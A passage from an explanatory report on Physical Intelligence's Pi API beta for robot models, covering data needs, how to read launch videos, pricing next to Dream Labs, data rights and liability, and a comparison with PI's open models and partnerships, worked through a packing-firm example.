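Fifty hours is much more than the 1 to 20 hours that PI found enough to fine-tune π0 in its own experiments, even though R-noid uses a newer model. This is probably because a robot at a golf course has to handle whatever comes out of the kitchen, which is a broader task than a robot needs to succeed at in a laboratory. If resetting the scene takes as long as recording, 50 hours of recordings take 100 hours to collect. One person working 40 hours a week would need two and a half weeks, which fits easily into the schedule.

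Almond could hardly have collected that much data for its spacers in four days. With one robot and the same time for resetting, it would have run out of time even if it had recorded around the clock. So it must have needed much less data, unless it had several robots or used older recordings. Developers planning a project can't compare Almond's four days directly with Robot.com's 12 weeks, because Almond had a robot doing one job in its own workshop, while Robot.com's schedule covers everything from a first visit to regular work for a customer.

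Chavez expected R-noid to be about 70 per cent autonomous in its first deployments, with people helping remotely with the rest. The published reports don't define this percentage. If it means time, a remote operator would control the robot for almost two and a half hours of an eight-hour shift. If it means orders, 30 in every 100 would need help, though some might need it for only a few seconds. This affects the cost, because one operator might be able to help three robots in the first case and many more in the second.

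Robot.com was better prepared for this than most new customers would be. It already had more than 500 robots in use, along with staff and systems for maintenance, remote control and data. It had also been developing custom models with PI since 2025. The packing firm would have to set up its own remote support or always keep someone near the robot.

A dozen customers have the robots, but that doesn't prove they are happy with them. The Next Web mentions surveys of companies that use humanoid robots in which as few as 23 per cent of buyers were satisfied. The figure covers the wider market, not R-noid specifically, but it is a good reason to ask how many customers renew their contracts.

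### How far to trust the videos

The videos are good evidence that a developer can get useful movements from a robot by connecting it to a PI model, but they are poor evidence of reliability. PI and its partners chose what to show, and the videos don't include the number of failed attempts or the hours a robot worked without help.

A short video of one success is compatible with a bad policy. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$ and its developers film $n$ independent attempts, the chance that they get at least one success to show is

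$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a success rate of only 20 per cent and ten attempts, this is 89 per cent.

A long, uncut recording is much better evidence of a robot's success rate, as long as the developers decide in advance when to film. Suppose the packing robot packs 20 boxes in a row without a mistake. A robot with a true success rate below 86 per cent would do this less than 5 per cent of the time, so the packing robot's true rate is probably higher than that.

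If the developers film all day and pick the best stretch afterwards, the same 20 boxes are much weaker evidence that the robot is reliable. At 100 boxes an hour, the robot makes 800 attempts in an eight-hour day. Even if it fails one time in five, it has about an 85 per cent chance of packing 20 in a row at some point that day. A company preparing a launch video will naturally use a good stretch, and need not be dishonest to do so.

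PI labels playback speed, so viewers can correct for it. The Actor video plays at twice normal speed, so tasks take twice as long as they appear to. At that speed, the packing firm's 36 seconds per box would look like 18. The Almond video needs no correction. Human help is harder to spot, because an operator can move the arms from another room or clear a jam before the recording starts.

The choice of companies also matters. PI says it gave early access to "a small number of companies" and was impressed by how quickly they began making progress, which is a weaker claim than saying they finished a product. It shows 14 companies and a hackathon. If these were all the early users, nearly any competent team can probably get something working, but if another 30 companies tried and gave up, a new customer's chances look much worse. PI could clarify much of this by publishing how many companies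 started, how many still use the API and how often their robots need help.

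## Access, price and rights over uploaded data

Developers have to request access to the Pi API through a waitlist linked from the launch post. Applicants have to say what they want to build, according to 家斌, a robotics entrepreneur in Singapore quoted in the 钛媒体 article. It is unclear what other information they have to give, how PI chooses among them, how long they wait or which countries it accepts them from. The examples from Japan and Switzerland suggest that PI doesn't limit access to the United States.

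A waitlist makes sense at this stage because every new customer needs computing power for fine-tuning, and some will need help. It also lets PI pick the tasks it can learn most from. The packing firm would probably improve its chances of admission by describing one specific job and a robot that can already record data. But it shouldn't promise customers a start date that depends on getting off the waitlist.

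### What the service might cost

Physical Intelligence had not published a price by late October, 家斌 said. According to Sacra's profile of the company, the beta announcement sets no standard price per robot or uniform contract, so two customers could get quite different deals.

The closest comparable public price is from Dream Labs, which opened its own API to everyone on 19 October. Its launch post, *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), offers the Dream-1 model from $3 an hour. This price covers use of the model without fine-tuning, and connecting a suitable robot takes a few lines of code.

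Dream-1 outputs where each gripper should go and how far it should open (吕, 2026, *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*). This makes it easier to use one model with many arms. But the model doesn't plan the path of the whole arm, so it can fail near obstacles or at the limits of a joint. It also can't control a moving base or a many-fingered hand.

The company's price is $3 an hour, which 吕 also reports and which is the safer number for planning. Koetsier (2026), in *Robot Brains For 75 Cents/Hour?*, gives a quarter of that price, 75 cents an hour, and doesn't explain the difference.

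Dream Labs sells fine-tuning separately. According to Koetsier, a customer sends in some demonstrations and gets a custom model within hours. Neither Koetsier nor 吕 gives a price for this, so developers can't yet compare it with the price of a ready-made model.

One robot working eight hours a day for 250 days runs for 2,000 hours a year. At $3 an hour, the model would cost $6,000, or 3 cents per box for the packing firm at 100 boxes an hour. This leaves out the robot itself and the people who help it. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, cites a figure of $30 an hour for the full cost of a worker, which the robot maker Agility Robotics uses in its own calculations. With that wage, and an Axol robot that lasts three years, the firm's main costs might look like this:

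| Cost | Per year | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Model, at Dream Labs' starting price | $6,000 | $3 |
| Axol with base, cameras and computer | $4,000 | $2 |
| Help with five failed boxes an hour, two minutes each | $10,000 | $5 |
| Total | $20,000 | $10 |

Recording 10 hours of demonstrations and spending another 10 hours resetting the table would add about $600 in wages. The firm would also have to pay for fine-tuning, repairs, setting up the robot and a reliable internet connection.

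The total is far below the $60,000 a year for a worker, but the firm saves the difference only if the robot packs as fast as a person and the helper has other work for the remaining 50 minutes of each hour. If someone has to stand beside the robot all day, the firm pays for both. Speed is also a concern, since Minevich cites a JPMorgan estimate that it currently takes about two humanoid robots to match one worker.

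PI's API fee would matter most to companies whose robots cost little per hour, which depends on the robot's price and working hours. Agility expects its next robot to cost roughly $400,000 over five years, or $40 an hour with one shift a day and $20 with two. It becomes cheaper than a worker who costs $30 an hour only if it runs for more than about 2,700 hours a year. A fee of $3 an hour would hardly change that calculation, but for Axol it would be higher than the hourly cost of the robot.

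The success rate can matter even more than the fee. If a person finishes every box the robot fails to pack, the cost per box is

$$c=\frac{f+h+w\,t\,n(1-p)}{n}$$

where $f$ is the hourly fee for the model, $h$ is the hourly cost of the robot, $w$ is the helper's hourly wage, $t$ is the time in hours to fix one failure, $n$ is the number of boxes per hour and $p$ is the success rate. With the numbers above and a success rate of 95 per cent, a box costs 10 cents. At 80 per cent, which is roughly what Koetsier reports for Dream-1 on simple picking and placing, it costs 25 cents.

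If fine-tuning through PI raised the packing robot's success rate from 80 to 95 per cent, PI could charge up to $18 an hour before the $3 model became the better deal. Dream Labs' own fine-tuning might achieve the same improvement for less. The packing firm should ask for an hourly price but compare the services by cost per finished box.

家斌 expects robot makers to pay for tests but is less sure that they will pay for long-term use. He thinks a continuing API fee would make many projects in China unprofitable, because labour is still relatively cheap in many workplaces there. He considers it more realistic to use PI's model to find out the most a robot can do, then choose where to invest. PI could still earn something from such tests, but far less than from robots that use its servers every working day.

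### Revenue and funding

Bloomberg's sources said PI had no revenue by late October, so the early users were probably not paying yet. The company can afford this for a while. It raised $600 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $5.6 billion, and Dina reports that investors valued it at $11.5 billion earlier in 2026. In October it was discussing raising at least $1 billion more at a valuation of about $20 billion, and two existing investors, Avenir and Lux Capital, were in talks to lead the round. Bloomberg's sources said the beta had increased interest in the round.

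Investors valued Skild AI, which also makes models for other companies' robots, at $14 billion in January. That was about 140 times the annual revenue rate it reported in September, which was more than $100 million. To have the same ratio at a $20 billion valuation, PI would need about $143 million a year in revenue. At $6,000 per robot per year, that would take almost 24,000 robots working a full shift, but Robot.com had placed fewer than 40 R-noids by June.

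PI could reach that figure with fewer robots if it charged more, so a low beta price would be a poor guide to later prices. But PI may not be able to raise its price much. Sacra warns that open models and offerings from large technology companies could push companies to compete on cost. Developers building a product on the API should check that it would still make money if the fee doubled.

### Who controls the data

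An API customer sends PI recordings for fine-tuning, and the robot also sends camera pictures whenever it works. With three cameras and a request every half-second, the packing robot would send 21,600 pictures an hour, or about 43 million a year. Some would show customers' addresses, unreleased products or workers' faces. A contract that covered only the uploaded recordings would not cover most of the pictures PI receives.

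PI's terms of service and privacy policy for the API don't appear to be public, though beta customers may well have received both. Outsiders therefore can't answer several basic questions:

| Question | Why it matters to the packing firm |
|---|---|
| Who owns the uploaded recordings? | The firm may want PI to delete them when it leaves |
| May PI train its general models on them? | Rivals that use PI could benefit |
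| Who owns the fine-tuned model, and can the customer download it? | The robot may stop working when the contract ends |
| What happens when PI replaces the base model? | The firm may have to fine-tune and test again |
| Which uses does PI forbid? | The firm may later want to put the robot in a hospital or a home |

The launch post doesn't make clear whether PI will train on customers' data, since learning from how people use the models could mean anything from counting failed tasks to training on customers' recordings. Sacra points out that releasing open models doesn't automatically give PI rights to customers' training data, so PI would need an agreement to get them.

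This problem extends beyond PI. Stapp (2026) writes in *Who Owns What Robots Learn?* that buyers of industrial automation increasingly face contracts that determine whether a supplier may train shared models on their production data. The packing firm should read the clause on training before it uploads anything, because removing the influence of one customer's recordings from a trained model is much harder than deleting the files.

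Frequent model updates help new projects but can be a nuisance for customers whose robots already work. PI has replaced its main model about every six months. If the API changed at the same pace, a customer would have to test the old version against the new one twice a year, with about 200 trials of each. A good contract would let the customer stay on a tested version for a fixed period and return to it if the new one performs worse.

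Customers should also expect few guarantees from a beta. The *Service Terms of Use* for Thinking Machines' hosted service for fine-tuning AI models warn that beta services may not be sufficiently available or suitable for commercial use. If PI has a similar clause, the packing firm could test the API but would be unwise to depend on it during a busy Christmas season.

It is also unclear which uses PI would refuse. Sacra sees elder care and defence as possible markets, and either could draw objections that packing boxes would not. Companies whose work is dangerous or politically sensitive should ask PI before they spend weeks recording data.

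### The risk of helping a rival

Gashero, the engineer who compared the service to AI infrastructure, objects to uploading data at all. A robotics company's most valuable assets are often its recordings from real robots, its examples of failure and its procedures for each site. If PI trained on them, he argues, the robotics company would give away its advantage to improve a model that also serves all its competitors. He expects the strongest companies, with the most experience of real sites, to be the least willing to share.

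PI's shirt-folding test makes this objection more serious, because π0.7 applied what it had learned from other robots' recordings. If PI added the packing firm's recordings to its general training data, a rival with different robot arms might benefit in the same way. Springenberg said that improvements mostly don't transfer between tasks yet, so the companies that gained most would probably be those doing the same job as the packing firm.

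A firm without a modelling team still has good reason to share its recordings. It can't do much with them alone, and it may gain more from a better packing robot than it loses by helping a competitor. Weave, which folds laundry in homes and laundromats, said in a February post by Physical Intelligence that working closely with PI had improved the quality and speed of its folding.

Sharing data could also help the whole industry. Dream Labs expects useful robots to produce more data, which would improve the models for the next robots. Its team had earlier adapted a model to a new robot with only 30 minutes of recordings, and the robot could then do tasks that weren't in the recordings. If a broadly trained model needs so little data from each new customer, that customer saves time because others shared their data first.

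But each firm still has a reason not to share its data. Suppose 20 packing firms each have 50 hours of recordings. If they all share, PI can train on 1,000 hours. If one firm keeps its recordings private, it still benefits from the other firms' 950 hours, and its rivals learn nothing from it. PI could change this by charging less to customers who share. At $30 an hour, 50 hours of recording and 50 hours of resetting cost a firm $3,000. A discount of that size would cover the expense, but perhaps not the lost advantage over rivals.

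PI can also fine-tune a model for one customer without using that customer's data for anyone else. A promise to keep the data separate would address most of Gashero's objection, though not the risk of a leak, which he also raised. PI may already make this promise in its contracts. Companies with especially sensitive recordings could start with a task they wouldn't mind a competitor seeing, such as closing an ordinary carton.

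### Installation on the customer's own systems

Some customers can't accept a public cloud service, whatever the contract terms. Industrial companies, government bodies and shops in China often have to keep their data on their own systems, and 钛媒体 reports that many of them want private installation, a dedicated cloud or a model that runs on site.

These arrangements protect different data. If PI fine-tunes a model on its own computers and the customer runs it on site, the customer sends PI its demonstrations but keeps its daily camera images. That would probably be enough for the packing firm, which could record its demonstrations with dummy goods and false addresses. A weapons factory would want to train the model on site too. It would then need its own powerful processors and someone to run them, which is much of the work the API is supposed to remove.

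Private installation would also be awkward for PI, because an unreleased model on a customer's server would be harder to protect and update, and PI would see less of how people use the model.

Sacra suggests that PI could bundle its models with safety software and small GPU servers, and charge robot makers a fee for each unit. This could suit customers who mainly want to keep their camera images on site. They would pay for a locked-down server instead of API access, but would still need a clear agreement about updates and what data the server may send to PI.

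### Who pays when a robot fails

Industry's last demand is clear responsibility. According to the 钛媒体 article, the parties can't write responsibility into the contract if the provider supplies only logs and evaluations and takes no part in acceptance tests, rollbacks or compensation. Customers would rather pay for a definite result.

PI could hardly pay for every failure. At 95 per cent reliability and 100 boxes an hour, the packing robot would fail 10,000 times a year. Refunding the whole $6,000 fee in the earlier example would provide only 60 cents per failure. A more sensible contract would treat crushed boxes as a normal running cost and set separate terms for injuries, serious damage and sudden drops in performance after an update.

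It can be hard to determine who caused an accident. If the robot drops a heavy item on a worker's foot, the reason might be a poor recording by the firm, a loose joint, an error in PI's model or a network stall that the local software handled badly. The evidence is split between PI's servers and the robot. Both sides would need to keep records of the model version, the camera images and the commands, or they could end up blaming each other without proof.

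Robot makers already put some of this responsibility on buyers. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) requires customers who license an interface for programming the four-legged robot's joints to acknowledge that their programs may make it behave unexpectedly. The company doesn't intend Spot for use in homes or near children, except as its documentation allows. European and British customers who buy Spot's arm must also agree to assess whether their intended use meets the legal requirements before putting it into service.

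PI has a good argument for similar terms, since it doesn't choose the robot, the site or the recordings. But a customer can't inspect the base model or control when PI changes it, so making the customer responsible for everything would be unfair. A limit on compensation could matter as much as the division of blame. If PI limited its liability to one year's fees, the packing firm in this example could recover at most $6,000, which might not pay for a damaged robot.

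Sacra lists accidents as a business risk for PI because they could lead to legal claims, attention from regulators and reluctance to use robots around people. PI therefore has reason to care about safety even if its contracts protect it from customers' claims. An injured visitor to the warehouse, who would not have signed those contracts, might sue PI, the robot maker and the packing firm.

Many customers may find it more practical to work with a company between them and PI. Minevich recommends that robotics companies sell completed work instead of robots. A company such as Ultra could use PI's model, supply the robots and remote helpers, and charge the warehouse for each packed order. It would be responsible to the warehouse for the result and would have to negotiate with PI over failures caused by the model. The warehouse would probably pay more per order, but it would have one contract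 and one company to call when a robot stopped.

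## How the API differs from PI's partnerships and open models

Before the October 2026 API beta, outside companies had to become PI's partners to use its newest models. Since February 2025, anyone has been able to download an older model and train it without asking PI. The API gives developers newer models than they can download, and they improve the results themselves instead of working closely with PI's staff, as partners do.

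### What PI released openly

Physical Intelligence released π0 and π0-FAST in its openpi repository on 4 February 2025, with code for running and fine-tuning them. π0-FAST followed instructions somewhat better than π0 but needed four to five times as much computing to run. The company also included versions for particular tasks, such as folding towels. Its collaborators had tested openpi before the release, and one had fine-tuned π0 to scoop trail mix ingredients.

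Physical Intelligence added π0.5 to openpi, its open-source repository, in September 2025, five months after presenting the model. The open models have since fallen further behind the company's newest models. In the API's launch post, Physical Intelligence linked to openpi for only π0 and π0.5, and π0.5 was 18 months old by then.

The download also leaves out parts of the original π0.5. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the page for a version that works with the LeRobot library, lists subtask prediction, action tokenisation and reinforcement learning among the parts PI did not release. Subtask prediction let the original model turn "clean the kitchen" into shorter instructions such as "open the fridge door". Without it, a developer has to supply those instructions some other way. For the packing firm, a simple program can send "fold the left flap" and then "fold the right flap", but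 a robot tidying an unfamiliar kitchen would need a more sophisticated method.

Action tokenisation turns movements into the FAST symbols described earlier. openpi supports these symbols for π0-FAST but trains π0.5 by flow matching alone, so developers can't fully repeat the combined training that PI used for π0.5.

PI also did not list its pre-training recordings among the material it released. It trained π0 on OXE, a public collection of recordings, and on its own recordings from seven types of robot. Developers can combine their own recordings with OXE's, but not with PI's.

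It isn't entirely clear which licence covers π0.5. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists openpi under Apache 2.0, which lets people use, change and sell the software if they keep its notices. That entry dates from February 2025, before PI added π0.5. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* labels the converted π0.5 weights with Google's Gemma licence instead, probably because PI built the model on one of Google's. Google's terms also allow commercial use but forbid certain purposes, and anyone who passes the model on must pass on those restrictions. A company that wants to sell robots that use π0.5 should read both licences.

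Many people have used the open models anyway. Hugging Face shows 21,342 downloads in one month for its version of π0.5 and lists 328 models that users fine-tuned from it. These numbers don't show how many of the models control a useful robot, but many teams outside PI can clearly fine-tune π0.5.

In its article on the API, 钛媒体 compares earlier open releases to an unfinished workpiece, because users have to prepare the data, train and test the model, and accept the consequences if it fails. This is a fair description of openpi. It also supports remote inference, using a program from PI that runs the model on a server and streams movements to the robot, but the user has to provide the server and keep it running.

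### How the partnerships worked

PI was already working with partners when it released π0. It offered to customise models for their uses, support new kinds of robot and test experimental features with them. The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (November 2025) named the robot maker AgiBot as a partner and reported that PI would spend some of the new funding on strategic partnerships.

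In February 2026, Physical Intelligence described its partnerships more fully in a post about two partners, Weave and Ultra. Partners connected their own hardware to PI's models and worked with the company to improve results on real jobs. PI wanted to show that its models worked outside the laboratory and to test them on varied tasks. It invited other interested companies to get in touch but did not offer a standard service.

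PI has not published the terms of these partnerships. Dina cites Bloomberg sources who said PI had no revenue by late October, so the partnerships probably earned it little or nothing. But PI clearly got data from robots doing paid work, which it would have struggled to collect by itself.

Chen Xiangyu, the robotics student quoted by 钛媒体, compares PI's business to that of Momenta, which sells driving software to several carmakers but doesn't build cars. The comparison fits the partnerships better than the API. A carmaker and its software supplier normally work together for a long time on each vehicle, while the API is meant to let a robot company work without PI's engineers.

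### What Weave and Ultra measured

Weave's robots fold laundry, and Ultra's pack online orders. Each company wrote its own part of the February post and reported these results:

| Company | Measure | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weave | Autonomy | Share of total time the robot worked by itself | Higher with π0.6 than with π0.5 |
| Weave | Missed grasps | Times per full laundry load that the robot missed two or more grasps in a row | 42% fewer after PI added Weave's data to pre-training |
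| Weave | Interventions | Times per full laundry load that a person had to help | 50% fewer after PI added Weave's data to pre-training |
| Ultra | Autonomy | Not defined | 96.4% over a full shift with π0.6 |
| Ultra | Success rate | Not defined, but presumably the share of attempts that succeeded | Higher with π0.6 than with π0.5 |
| Ultra | Throughput | Items packed per hour | Higher after PI added Ultra's data to pre-training |

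The robots did these jobs for real customers. Weave filmed its robot in a San Francisco laundromat, where it had to fold shirts, shorts and trousers of many sizes and fabrics. One misplaced corner can spoil a fold, so Weave's remote staff step in when the result would otherwise not be presentable.

The missed-grasp measure leaves out single misses, so the count doesn't change if the robot drops a sleeve once and picks it up on the next try. This is reasonable because a quick recovery takes little time, but it means the 42 per cent doesn't apply to every failed grasp.

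The reliability of Weave's percentages also depends on how many loads it counted, which the post doesn't mention. If Weave had counted one load with each model and seen interventions fall from 16 to 8, the difference could easily be due to chance. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 15 per cent of the time, assuming interventions happen independently. With ten loads per model, a fall from 160 to 80 would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

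Ultra's 96.4 per cent could be a share of time, which would mean a person was in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, or a share of items, which would mean about 36 in every 1,000 needed help. Either would be a good result for a robot packing varied goods.

Ultra also noticed changes that are harder to measure. π0.6 followed instructions more closely, so Ultra could break a job into smaller steps and rearrange them for different customers. It had more ways to recover from unusual situations and stuck to the one it chose. The packing firm would benefit from both, since its goods and cartons vary.

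Both companies sell robots and had reason to present their results favorably. Their first-hand accounts are useful, but an outside test would be stronger evidence.

### Why the partners' gains may not carry over to the API

One of the two kinds of improvement in the February results came from replacing π0.5 with π0.6. API customers should get this kind of gain, because PI plans to keep offering them its latest models.

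The other improvement came from adding the partner's own recordings to pre-training. For each company, PI fine-tuned two versions of π0.6, one pre-trained with the company's data and one without, and compared them. Weave's 42 and 50 per cent are therefore improvements over fine-tuning alone.

PI has publicly described the API as offering fine-tuning on uploaded data. It is unclear whether PI will also add a customer's data to pre-training, either automatically or on request, since neither Li nor 钛媒体 mentions such an option. Customers hoping for results like Weave's may want to ask PI about this before signing up.

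A customer without this option might still get part of the gain. The February post doesn't make clear whether the fine-tuning already used all of the partner's recordings. If PI fine-tuned on a small selection but pre-trained on all of them, some of the improvement may have come from more data, and an API customer could recover some of it by uploading more recordings. If both stages used the same recordings, the benefit must have come from training on them alongside data from other robots, which is harder to reproduce.

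Adding data to pre-training would also be slow. PI can fine-tune a model for one customer at any time, but it can add a customer's recordings to pre-training only when it trains a new base model or continues training an old one. PI has recently released about one main model every six months, so a firm that uploaded data just after a release might wait half a year to benefit.

A small customer might not notice much difference even then. The packing firm's 10 hours of demonstrations would be less than 0.1 per cent of the more than 10,000 hours used to train the open models, though PI could give them extra weight. A company with 20 robots working eight hours a day could record 10,000 hours in about three months. Partners that already have robots at work can therefore contribute much more data, and would probably benefit more.

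Gashero fears that PI will train its general models on customers' recordings, which would help those customers' rivals. The Weave results suggest that the customer who supplied the recordings can benefit too. A firm that refuses to let PI use its data for pre-training protects its advantage but may give up a better model for its own robots.

### Choosing between the three routes

| | Open models | Partnership | API beta |
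|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 | Newer models, such as π0.6 for Weave and Ultra | PI's latest models, with no version named publicly |
| Who trains | The user | PI does the pre-training; the division of other work is not public | PI's computers, on the customer's data |
| Who runs the model | The user, on the robot or a server | Depends on the arrangement | PI, through its hosted gateway |
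| Control over weights | The user keeps a copy, within the licence | Not public | No download announced |
| Help from PI | Public issue tracker and email | Close work with PI | Mostly self-service; the amount of support is not public |
| Data leaving the company | None required | Recordings, at least for Weave and Ultra | Demonstrations, plus camera images while the robot works |
| Skills needed | Robotics and machine learning | Robotics and knowledge of the job | Robotics, data collection and judging failures |

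Open models suit university laboratories and companies with their own machine-learning engineers. They are also the safest choice for a company that can't send its data off-site or needs its robot to work without the internet. However, the open models are older and take more work to use. For example, PI has tested openpi on only one version of Linux, and openpi's version for the popular PyTorch software doesn't support LoRA, a way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources.

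The API is a better fit for teams that know their robot or their customers' work but not how to train a model. Li makes the same distinction, saying that hardware makers understand their machines, application companies understand the job, and neither should have to become experts in models first. The packing firm is one of these teams, so the API suits it if it can accept the connection and the data terms.

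A partnership makes most sense for a company that has many robots in use, or a machine very unlike those PI has trained on. Actor's wheel loader is a good example of such a machine, since PI could learn a lot from it and Actor would have found few open examples to copy. A firm with a single packing robot has less to offer PI and might do better to hire a company like Ultra.

While the packing firm waits for access to the API, it could pay an engineer to fine-tune π0.5 on its recordings. It could later give the same recordings to the API and compare the two models on the robot. If the API's model packed only slightly more boxes, the firm might prefer the open one, which it can keep and run for as long as it likes.

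Companies can also use more than one route. PI still works closely with partners, and Ultra is both a partner and an API user. Robot.com was developing a custom model with PI before it became an early API user. Companies like these may be able to try new tasks more quickly through the API and still get help from PI's engineers on the hardest ones.
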